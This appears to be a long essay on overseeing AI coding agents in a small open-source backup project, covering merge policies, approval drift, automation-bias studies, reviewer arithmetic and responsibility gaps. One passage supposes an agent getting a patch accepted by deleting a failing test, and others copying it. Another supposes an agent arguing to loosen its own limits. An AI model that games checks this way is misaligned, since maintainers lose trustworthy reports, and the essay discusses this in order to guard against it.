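A duty is harder to enforce than a ban. Joshi and colleagues' software can block a merge, but when an agent owes a summary, it can only record that duty and alert someone if the deadline passes. Their prototype made each decision in under ten milliseconds on one machine, although it only simulated the check on approvers' credentials. They acknowledge that writing such policies currently takes expertise in both governance and logic. Three volunteers would do better to borrow the five categories and write the rules in plain sentences.

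Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, separates the parties further. One part of the system proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies it before the action is carried out. The design is for large organisations and has no test results. In a group of three, the smallest useful version is probably to have one person write a setting and another switch it on.

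### Putting the policy in the agent's instructions

Pasting a policy into an agent's instructions is much easier than building a check outside the agent. But models have trouble with rules of precedence, and a long policy can also interfere with the agent's work. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, added an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters to agents' instructions and tested the agents on simulated healthcare administration. The tasks included prior authorisation, in which an agent prepares a request for an insurer to approve treatment in advance, and utilisation management, in which it handles the insurer's side.

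| Model | Tasks | Passed without the procedure | Passed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | Both kinds | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The procedure lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average partial-credit score on utilisation management by 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3.6, a much smaller model, did better with a one-sentence instruction to check that its changes had been saved than with the whole procedure, and passed 4 out of 20 with that instruction. On prior authorisation, Opus 4.8 did best when given a description of what a finished case required, based on that case's own policy and published standards. With that description, it passed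 17 of 25 on a single attempt.

These samples are too small to rank the approaches firmly. The comparisons used between 5 and 25 tasks per model and type of work, each run once, and the difference between 2 and 4 passes out of 20 could easily be chance. Johnson and Naimi tested only text in the instructions, not enforced rules or human approval. The results still give the maintainers a reason to keep the agents' instructions short and specific to the patch, and to have software enforce the limits.

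### How approval loosens without a decision

*Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes payment agents that began as advisers, flagging odd transactions and waiting for a person to act. Because the agents were reliable, their operators relaxed the confirmation requirement, then raised the limits on what the agents could do alone and connected them to more systems. Each step was reasonable, but together they produced a powerful agent under rules meant for a cautious pilot program, and Saxena, the paper's author, writes that "no one made the decision at all."

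Saxena's account comes from conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks, so we can't tell from it how common the pattern is. The article also recommends a risk classification that Saxena's own institute developed. Still, the mechanism is easy to recognise in the backup project, where four increases of 40% each would raise a ten-line limit to thirty-eight lines, the size of the bad patch, without any single increase looking dramatic.

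The maintainers are more tempted to loosen the policy than to tighten it because they see the queue every week, while bad merges are rare and may take months to discover. A good record can also reassure them more than it should. If the merging agent has applied 140 patches over ten weeks with no harm, the true rate of harmful patches could still plausibly be as high as 2%, or about one every three or four weeks at the same pace.

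Joshi and colleagues would make the limit part of the governed policy, so that raising it needs authorisation and leaves a record. This prevents silent changes, but the maintainers could still approve a series of small increases. They should compare any new limit with the value at the last full review as well as with the current value. An expiry date on the limit forces such a review, provided the limit becomes stricter if nobody renews it.

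The order of precedence between settings can also loosen a rule. For some settings in GitHub's agent workflows, such as spending limits, a value in a single workflow overrides the project's value, which overrides the organisation's. This order is convenient for defaults, but a ban on touching the deletion code needs the opposite order. Otherwise, anyone who can edit one workflow can make an exception.

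### Wikipedia's bot approvals

The English Wikipedia has governed automated editors for about two decades. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot must be harmless and useful, have approval, use its own account, and have a responsible operator. A body of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, supervises bots on technical matters and quality. The process has four stages:

1. The operator applies in public, describing the task and how the bot will do it.
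2. If the idea seems sound, a member of the group allows a short trial, typically limited to a number of edits or days.
3. The group examines the trial edits and may then approve the bot for that task. A different task usually needs another application.
4. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions, and the group can withdraw its approval.

Approving an agent for a specific task is safer than approving it in general. The maintainers might trust the merging agent with the manual but not with the deletion code, and a general approval would cover both. They could also copy the trial by having the agent list the patches it would have merged for two weeks, while people do the merging. Giving the agent its own account also matters, because merges it made under Joel's name would be hard to tell from his.

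Wikipedia's editors have also argued about how to choose the members of the group that approves bots. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) describes complaints that the group chose its own members, and an editor's attempt in May 2007 to have the group's page deleted. The group then tried letting anyone with suitable experience join. That trial ended in February 2008, after a member who had joined by self-nomination hastily approved a bot that didn't follow the rules.

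Neither arrangement fully suits a group of three. Wikipedia can usually find an approver who has no connection to the bot, but in the backup project Joel operates both agents and would also be the most knowledgeable judge of them. The others can at least require approval from Ruta or Wen as well as Joel.

### Open-source rules on AI contributions

Many software projects wrote rules on AI in 2025 and 2026, mostly about patches from outside contributors. In 2025 QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, adopted a policy of declining contributions that include AI-generated content, because of doubts about copyright and licensing. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, adopted a more permissive policy that year. Its contributors may use AI but remain accountable for the result, and an AI system may not be the final judge of a contribution. Early in 2026 LLVM, a set of tools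 for building programming languages, required contributors to review AI-generated work themselves before asking others to review it. It also barred agents from acting in the project's spaces without a person's approval.

A ban is simple to state but hard to enforce, since a maintainer often can't tell how somebody wrote a patch. A disclosure rule has the same weakness. If the rule is that contributors must understand and answer for their patches, the maintainer can at least ask them questions about the code.

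These rules rarely form a complete policy. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 GitHub repositories as they stood on 14 June 2026. The audit found instructions for agents and scattered rules on disclosure or responsibility, but no project that coordinated its rules on risk levels, required evidence, human responsibility and review. The repositories were chosen for variety, not at random, and the result depends on a strict definition of coordination. When a second researcher coded fifteen of the repositories, most disagreements were about whether rules were scattered or coordinated.

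Gao and colleagues propose a file, kept with the project's code, that lists risky areas and the evidence each kind of change needs. The contributor's agent prepares the evidence, the contributor confirms it, and a maintainer decides. In a test with fifteen people and their reviewing agents, reviews gave the exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the prepared material and in 15 of 37 without it. Since that material included a summary of the risk, the test mainly shows that the information reached reviewers, not that a real contributor would have labelled the risk correctly.

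Some projects have also written down how they change their rules. PALS's *Governance*, which covers a standard for describing particle accelerators, requires a unanimous vote of the steering committee to change the governance structure. The committee has two members, so either can block a change. In Vexa, another open-source project, the process starts when something unexpected happens. People help find the cause and review a written decision. The project then derives a new principle from that decision, and an automatic check that enforces the principle. The backup project could treat the bad merge in this way, so that people would know the reason for the new rule.

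### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom identified eight features common among communities that had managed shared resources for generations. She did not call them necessary for success. Most apply to the backup project in some form.

| Principle | In the backup project |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A list of people and agents with access, each with a separate account |
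| Rules that suit local conditions | Stricter rules for the deletion code than for the manual |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | All three maintainers take part in amendments |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Ruta and Wen check automatic merges |
| Sanctions that start small | An agent loses access to one folder before it loses all access |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A contributor can appeal to a maintainer |
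| Outside authorities respect the group's right to make rules | The hosting platform lets the project set its own limits |
| Smaller units nested within larger ones | Rules for one folder sit within rules for the whole project |

The first principle needs some adapting for software, because someone who copies a program doesn't leave less for others the way a farmer who takes water does. The scarce resource in a software project is the maintainers' attention, and a contributor with an agent can use up a week of it in an evening. Limiting how many unreviewed patches one contributor may have open would protect that attention better than limiting who can read the code.

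Participation is a more serious problem. In Ostrom's cases, the people who made the rules usually depended on the resource themselves. The housing co-op depended on the deletion code, but it had no say in the forty-line limit and couldn't have known about it. The maintainers can't consult thousands of users about every threshold, but they could publish the policy and invite comments before they loosen a rule on code that can destroy data.

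Sanctions also work differently on agents than on people. A small fine reminds a farmer of the rules and of neighbours' disapproval. Taking away an agent's access limits the damage it can do, but the agent learns nothing from this unless someone also changes its instructions. To influence behaviour, a sanction has to apply to people, for example by requiring Joel to get approval for every edit after he makes one without announcing it.

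The seventh principle assumes that outside authorities leave the group alone. But a company that supplies a model can change or withdraw it, and the maintainers have no vote. They can decide in advance how to respond, for example by suspending automatic merges until the new model has completed a trial.

### A one-page policy for the backup project

This policy keeps the division of powers that leaves low-risk patches to the merging agent, and fills the gaps that the bad merge exposed.

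1. **Scope.** The policy covers both agents and every patch to the shared code. The protected files are the code that deletes or restores backups, the tests for that code, the agents' settings, and this policy.
2. **Permitted actions.** The reviewing agent may run tests, rate patches, comment, send patches back and propose its own. The merging agent may merge. Neither may do anything else in the project's systems.
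3. **Conditions.** A patch is low-risk if the tests pass, the reviewing agent finds no fault, no maintainer's comment is waiting for an answer, and the patch touches no protected file. It may change at most forty lines, counting the same contributor's other patches to the same files that week.
4. **Approvers.** A low-risk patch from a person needs no approval. Every other patch needs approval from one named maintainer who didn't write it. Changes to the settings or this policy follow part 8 instead. Agents have no vote.
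5. **Deadline.** Low-risk patches wait forty-eight hours, and any maintainer can stop one. Other patches wait until someone decides. After five days, the reviewing agent reminds all three maintainers.
6. **Record.** For each merge, the log shows what changed, what the tests didn't cover, who approved it and which version of the policy applied. Ruta and Wen take turns reading ten automatic merges a month.
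7. **Expiry.** After six months, the limit falls to ten lines unless two maintainers renew it. If either agent's model changes, automatic merging stops until the agents complete a two-week trial and two maintainers approve.
8. **Amendment.** Any maintainer may tighten a limit or stop an agent at once, and must tell the others. Loosening a limit takes two maintainers and a week's notice to all three. Shortening the list of protected files or changing this part takes all three.

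The merging agent's part of this fits in a few lines:

```
if the patch changes the settings or this policy:
    follow part 8
else if it isn't low-risk, or the reviewing agent wrote it:
    merge only after the named maintainer approves
else if 48 hours have passed and no maintainer has objected:
    merge
else:
    wait
```

Counting a contributor's patches together stops someone from splitting an eighty-line change into two that each pass. The forty-eight-hour wait is the compromise that had the highest total score when the three maintainers' preferences counted equally. On GitHub, the project can enforce the rule on protected files by requiring a review from listed people before anyone merges a change to those files. An administrator may be able to bypass that setting, so the monthly check should include changes to the access settings.

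Under this policy, the bad patch would have waited for a named maintainer. That person might still have missed the fault, but the record would have shown that the tests covered only daily use.

The maintainers wrote the amendment rule so that a limit is easier to tighten than to loosen. Requiring all three members' consent is risky because one member who disagrees or disappears can block a change. The maintainers accept that risk for the two provisions whose removal would make every other limit easy to remove. If a member doesn't reply for a month, the other two can end that person's membership.

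Agents may propose amendments, but only as drafts that a maintainer adopts and defends. The reviewing agent sees every patch, so it may be the first to notice that most objections concern one folder, or that people approve a certain kind of change without asking questions. Neither agent can edit the settings or count as one of the two maintainers. An agent instructed to keep the queue short will probably keep finding reasons to raise the limit, and the three volunteers may eventually agree out of fatigue. The project should therefore allow agents only one set of proposals every three months, with the evidence for and against each change.

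## Whether several people check an agent better than one

The backup project's new policy sends every risky patch to one named maintainer. After what happened to the housing co-op, Ruta could reasonably ask for two. Hospitals have two radiologists read the same mammogram for the same reason. Whether a second person helps depends on how both behave once they know about each other.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

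If two people each miss 20% of errors and work independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This assumes that each checks as carefully as they would alone and that they don't tend to overlook the same things. When each person misses a share $p$ of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of $\phi$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p).$$

| Each person misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.3 |
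| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 9% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 16% | 23.2% |

Two people who each check less carefully and share some blind spots can do worse than one careful person who misses 20% of the agent's errors. Even if they share no blind spots, they do no better than the careful person once each misses about 45%, because together they then miss about 20%.

The reviewing agent notified all three maintainers on the Friday of the bad patch. If each had been 80% likely to look at the patch whatever the others did, the chance that nobody would look would have been 0.8%. That chance would have been 51% if each was only 20% likely to look because the others had also been notified.

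People sometimes put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which psychologists call social loafing. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), it is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when the contributions duplicate each other. But a group can also make people try harder, for instance if they know someone will judge their work or if they have to make up for a weak partner. Arithmetic alone can't show which effect is larger.

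### Pairs watching the same machine

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it. Joel made an omission error when he trusted the low-risk rating. If Ruta rejected a good patch only because the agent found fault with it, that would be a commission error.

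In one of Skitka's experiments, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events they had to respond to. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of a hundred. A group that removed its reviewing agent to avoid automation bias might likewise miss more faults overall.

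Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

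Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each, and pairs did no better than individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in the journal version of the study. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events, two people checking independently should both miss only about 10%. A companion study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

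The co-pilots were also doing sums and had no buttons to press, so they weren't full second checkers. But volunteers who read notices between other jobs are in a similar position.

Telling some students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reduce errors, and neither did showing some the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Adding "please check carefully" to the reviewing agent's notices would therefore probably achieve little. Teaching students about automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but had no effect on omission errors.

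Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured how much people cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks in a simulated chemical plant. Participants who shared the checking with a partner did less of it than those who worked alone. As a result, the number of automated decisions checked by at least one member of a pair was not significantly different from the number one person checked alone. In a similar experiment with 46 people, those who expected feedback on their own checking did more of it than those who simply had a partner.

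### Checking in turn

People can also check work one after another, as code reviewers often do. In her 2024 study, Cymek had people search 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. They worked on separate computers, and Cymek calculated each pair's score by combining two people's results.

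In the first experiment, with sixty people, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and neither inspector relaxed. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw scripted marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, although the difference from working alone could be due to chance. In the last part of the session, the scripted partner marked nothing, missing all nine targets. Pairs still found 67% of these targets, while people working alone found 36%.

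A second checker clearly helped here, whether or not the second could see the first's answers. The participants had nothing else to do, which Cymek thinks may explain why they relaxed less than people in the chemical plant studies. They also missed most targets when working alone, which left plenty for a second person to find. In real mammography, some studies found that a second reader detected slightly more cancers, others found no difference, and in one the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

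False alarms also rose in Cymek's experiments, from 1.6 per person working alone to 3.0 per pair in the first experiment and 4.3 in the second. For a software project, a false alarm means rejecting or delaying a good patch. If either of two reviewers can block a patch and each independently objects to 10% of good ones, together they will block 19%.

### Inspecting after a robot

A maintainer who reads a patch after the reviewing agent has rated it is already a second checker. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects.

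People working after the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, and people working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent about the same time on each board, searched about the same area and reported the same effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who worked after the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a log showing that Wen had a patch open for ten minutes is weak evidence of how well Wen read it.

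The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because the test appears to be one-sided and a two-sided test would fall just short of significance. The robot still helped. It found 19 of the 24 defects in the last part and people found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 93%, compared with roughly 80% for people working alone throughout the session. The loss of attention matters most for faults the machine tends to miss, such as the one in the bad patch.

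### When the agent is an "employee"

None of these experiments used a current AI agent. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, came closer by testing whether how an AI system is described changes how carefully people check its work. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

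In the experiment that followed, managers had twenty minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. All saw the same drafts, but Wiles and colleagues told some that the drafts came from an AI tool, some that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. The analysis covers 813 managers, except for error detection, where it covers 713.

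The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Asking for this review earned them a bonus if they had caught fewer than half the errors and cost them if they had caught more. The table shows the effect of saying "AI employee" instead of "AI tool".

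| Outcome | Effect among all managers | "AI tool" result in firms with agents on charts | Effect in those firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score (0 to 1) | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Errors caught | −0.3 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another review | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

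Across all managers, none of these effects was significant at the usual 5% level. For the F1 score, the results rule out an average change of more than about 0.04 in either direction. The headline figures, a 16% drop in error detection as measured by F1 score and a 44% rise in requests for review, apply only to managers whose firms list agents on charts. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%.

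Summaries of the research don't always make this clear. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, gives an 18% drop, and a short notice of the article by their employer, the consulting firm BCG, doesn't mention the subgroup. The figures above come from a March 2026 draft labelled "preliminary". HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the drop in the July version is about 16%, again in the subgroup.

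### What the subgroup can support

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so comparing managers in the subgroup who saw different labels is still a fair test, but the sample is small. If the subgroup made up 23% of the participants, it had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label.

The comparison between the two kinds of firm is weaker because firms chose for themselves whether to put agents on charts. Those that did were larger and had more junior managers. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by firm size, industry or use of AI, but the firms could still differ in ways that nobody measured.

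Researchers who look at enough subgroups will also find an effect in one of them by chance. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes. The public part doesn't mention dividing managers by organisation charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned this comparison.

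The evidence that the two kinds of firm differ is stronger for the rise in requests for review (p ≈ 0.004) than for the F1 score (p ≈ 0.03). With eight independent comparisons and no real effects, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower, and about a 3% chance of at least one of 0.004 or lower.

Besides the word "employee", the descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some may have checked ALEX-3 less because it seemed to have a longer record.

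The subgroup result is a good reason to run a larger experiment in firms that list agents on their organization charts, and to be careful about giving agents job titles in the meantime. It doesn't establish that calling an agent an employee makes people in general careless.

Most managers had missed more than half the errors, so asking for another review was usually the right choice. If a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed, managers in the subgroup with the "AI tool" label and their second reviewers would together catch about 49% of the errors. The figure would also be about 49% with the "AI employee" label, because those managers ask for help more often. But if that label makes the second reviewer less careful too, the figure falls to about 45%. In either case, the "AI employee" group spends 44% more time on second reviews.

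In a group of three, the second reviewer has usually heard the same description of the agent as the first. Ruta might ask Wen to look at a patch because Ruta doesn't feel responsible for checking the agent, and Wen might skim it because Ruta has already seen it.

### Two people by law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires two checkers in one situation. The article covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although Skitka's results suggest that awareness does little to help people notice what a machine has failed to flag.

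The two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The word "separately" suggests that each person should judge independently, but the article has no rule on whether one may see the other's answer first.

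These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Reviewing patches for a backup program isn't a listed use, so Article 14 doesn't require Ruta, Joel and Wen to do anything. It may apply to a diagnostic system in a clinic.

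### Agents that might copy each other

A group may also have to check several agents that can see each other's work. If one agent gets a patch accepted by deleting a failing test, another agent that reads the patch might do the same, even if it wouldn't have cheated on its own.

A trial in which an agent works alone wouldn't reveal that risk. If agents do copy each other, cheating will tend to come in clusters, which a small random sample can easily miss. So if Ruta finds a patch that passed because it weakened a test, she could learn more by reading the other patches from around that time than by drawing another random sample. The maintainers could also keep that patch out of any history the reviewing agent reads when writing its own patches.

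### Review rules for the backup project

No one has yet run an experiment in which a group of colleagues reviews an agent's work over months, so any rules have to rely on studies of cockpits, factories and individual managers. Those studies suggest a few changes to how the maintainers carry out their policy.

The policy already requires a named reviewer, but naming someone in a file may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, while pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Still, having the reviewer accept each patch by replying to the notice takes little effort. If the reviewer doesn't reply within two days, the agent can ask another maintainer.

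A second named reviewer makes sense for the code that deletes or restores backups. Suppose 5% of patches to that code contain a serious fault, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of faults. For every 125 patches submitted, the second reviewer then stops one bad patch that the first missed (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008). For changes to the manual, with faults in perhaps 0.5% of patches, the second reviewer would stop one for every 1,250 submitted, and a missed fault would do less harm. Any maintainer can require the extra approval at once, because doing so tightens the policy.

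People loaf less when their contribution is distinct, so each reviewer could also have their own question to answer. Ruta might ask what the tests leave out, and Wen might ask which users the change could hurt. Both should still judge the whole patch, because otherwise only one person would check each question.

Each reviewer should write down a first judgement before seeing the agent's rating or the other reviewer's opinion. A sentence is enough, such as "Looks safe, but I don't know what happens after a long gap." Cymek's pairs did about equally well whether or not they saw earlier marks, so recording a judgement first may not always catch more faults. But the students who followed the robot did worse on the defects it had missed, which are the faults the project most needs a person to catch. Reviewers should read the agent's notes afterwards and change their minds if the notes are convincing.

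The maintainers can also use independent judgements to make a rough estimate of how many faults they missed. If Ruta finds eight faults over several months, Wen finds six in the same patches, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or twelve. They have found ten between them, so about two remain. If they tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, the true number is higher.

Seeded errors are faults that someone plants to test the reviewers. Airport scanners similarly add fake weapons to X-ray images, because people who rarely find anything tend to miss the few real cases. Once a month, one maintainer could put a faulty patch in a separate copy of the project, where the merging agent can't apply it, and ask the others to review it as usual. All three maintainers should agree to this beforehand, and whoever plants the fault should reveal it the same day.

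The seeded faults should resemble those the agent misses, such as a deletion rule that works only on machines in daily use. An agent could write them, but it might plant only the kinds of fault it can already find. A reviewer who catches eight of ten seeded faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the maintainers shouldn't use the results to rank each other. The exercise is more useful for keeping people alert and showing them what they overlook.

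The last rule is to limit how much each person reviews. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question. In Cymek's first experiment, people spent 8.8 seconds per image at the start of a session of about an hour and 6.9 seconds at the end, but they found about as many targets. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues for using scarce review time where it improves quality most, since a reviewer who rechecks a reliable part of a program has less time for a fragile one.

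The maintainers could start by limiting each person to reviewing three risky patches per week, with at most two in one sitting. This limit is a guess. Once a maintainer reaches it, further patches wait, even if that delays a release. If reviewers catch fewer seeded faults in busy weeks than in quiet ones, the limit is probably too high.

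## Who answers for the outcome

The housing co-op has emailed to ask what happened to its accounts. Its treasurer will probably also want to know whether it could happen again and who will pay for rebuilding the records. Listing the causes doesn't settle who should answer for the loss, because there are too many of them. The accounts would probably still exist if the contributor had written a different patch, if Joel had left the limit at ten lines, or if any one of the three maintainers had objected before Saturday morning.

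### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Dennis Thompson gave the problem that name in 1980, writing about government officials. It can arise without AI agents, since three volunteers could have let the same patch through, each trusting the other two to read it.

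Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. On his account, people are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If what a machine has learned makes its behaviour unpredictable, no person meets that condition, and nobody can hold the machine responsible either. The merging agent creates no such gap, since it follows a fixed rule that the maintainers could have worked through by hand. The reviewing agent comes closer, because nobody could have predicted that it would miss this particular fault. But it was foreseeable that it would miss some faults, and Joel decided how much damage a missed one could do.

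The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, the person nearest the machine in Elish's cases shields the system and the company behind it from blame. The bank employees who had to explain an AI arbiter's refusals were in a similar position, and Ruta could end up in that position for having seen the notice. But the volunteer at the housing co-op who fitted the new disk and started the program was nearest the harm. The co-op's other members may well blame the volunteer, who had no way of knowing about the new deletion rule.

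Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the maintainers address the problem of many hands by making one person answer for everything the agents do, but that person can't change the agents' settings, the person becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for actions they had little power to prevent.

### Whether it matters that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Peter Königs questions whether responsibility gaps are a real problem. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) call this position deflationary and describe it as the view that existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. People already cope with plenty of harm that is nobody's fault. If a storm damages the co-op's roof, the insurer pays without looking for a culprit. Similarly, the co-op may need its records rebuilt more than it needs someone to blame.

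That reply is convincing about blame but less so about other kinds of responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, all of which appear to some degree in the backup project.

| Gap | What is missing | In the backup project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | Several people were slightly careless, perhaps none of them enough to punish |
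| Moral accountability | People who can explain to each other why it happened | The reviewing agent gave a rating without reasons, so no maintainer can say why it found no fault |
| Public accountability | An institution that explains itself to the people it affects | The co-op has written, and nobody has the job of replying |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing the harm as their job | Nobody had taken on the question of idle machines |

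Insurance could make a culpability gap tolerable, but it wouldn't give the treasurer an explanation or prompt anyone to ask about idle machines. Three volunteers can do both with little effort.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) think that the word "autonomous" causes part of the trouble. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral rules, which, in their view, no current AI system can do. Blaming a failure on "autonomous behaviour" hides the people who chose the system's goals and permissions, while sounding like a complete explanation. Saying "the agent merged it" would hide the role of Joel, who set up the agent and wrote the forty-line limit.

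Medsker and Virmani still see an accountability vacuum, because no single person controls every link in the chain, agents act too fast for people to intervene, and legal rules don't fit the way agents fail. Speed wasn't the cause here, since twelve hours was enough time for anyone watching to intervene.

### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

A group's decision procedure can also create a responsibility gap, with or without AI. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. They give the example of a dean who avoids an unpopular decision by passing it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, because none could have prevented it alone. The dean is responsible, because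 the dean could have decided either way before handing the matter over.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two possible outcomes always leaves someone responsible if and only if every route through it passes a point where one person can settle the outcome either way. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. The proof assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far, and the conditions are more complicated if they don't. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible at once and each can blame the others. A procedure that never allows this must also be an elected dictatorship, and if only two people take part, one of them must have all the power.

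By this definition, if the maintainers decide on a patch by majority vote, none of them is individually responsible for it. Under the rule on the day of the bad merge, any maintainer could have stopped the patch, so all three are responsible for merging it. Under the new policy, the named maintainer can refuse a risky patch, so at least one person is responsible for every risky patch that goes in.

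The definition is demanding, because it makes Wen responsible for all fourteen automatic merges in a week, even if Wen had no time to read them. For cases where people lack information, Naumov and Tao also require that the person knew how to prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the other one, but nobody would blame them, because they didn't know which was which. The maintainers all knew that an objection would stop the merge, but none of them knew that the merge would destroy anyone's accounts. The maintainers are therefore more clearly responsible for letting in an unread patch than for the loss that followed.

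### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga make a much stronger claim. They argue that in some groups of people and agents, no division of responsibility can be acceptable, whatever procedure the group uses. They start from four premises:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share of the responsibility.
2. Nobody's share can exceed their ability to foresee the outcome, measured as its probability given what they know and do.
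3. At least one share must be substantial, meaning above a fixed minimum.
4. The shares must add up to one, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that contain at least one person and one agent. In the backup project, the reviewing agent's ratings determine what the merging agent applies. A maintainer sees the results and adjusts the reviewing agent's instructions, and the cycle repeats. In the theorem, an agent's autonomy is the product of two fractions: how often it acts in ways its supervisor wouldn't have approved, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with 0.9 on one and 0.8 on the other has an autonomy of 0.72.

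Let $A$ be the lowest autonomy of any agent in a loop of $n$ members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above $1-A$, because part of what the agents do is hidden from everyone else. The rest is short. By premise 2, no share is larger than $1-A$. The outcome in question is one that only the loop's members can affect, so by premise 1 nobody else has a share. The shares therefore add up to at most $n(1-A)$, and premise 4 requires them to reach one:

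$$n(1-A) \geq 1, \quad\text{so}\quad A \leq 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Above that threshold, called the Accountability Horizon, the premises contradict each other. Premise 3 isn't needed for the contradiction, although a high minimum share would lower the threshold.

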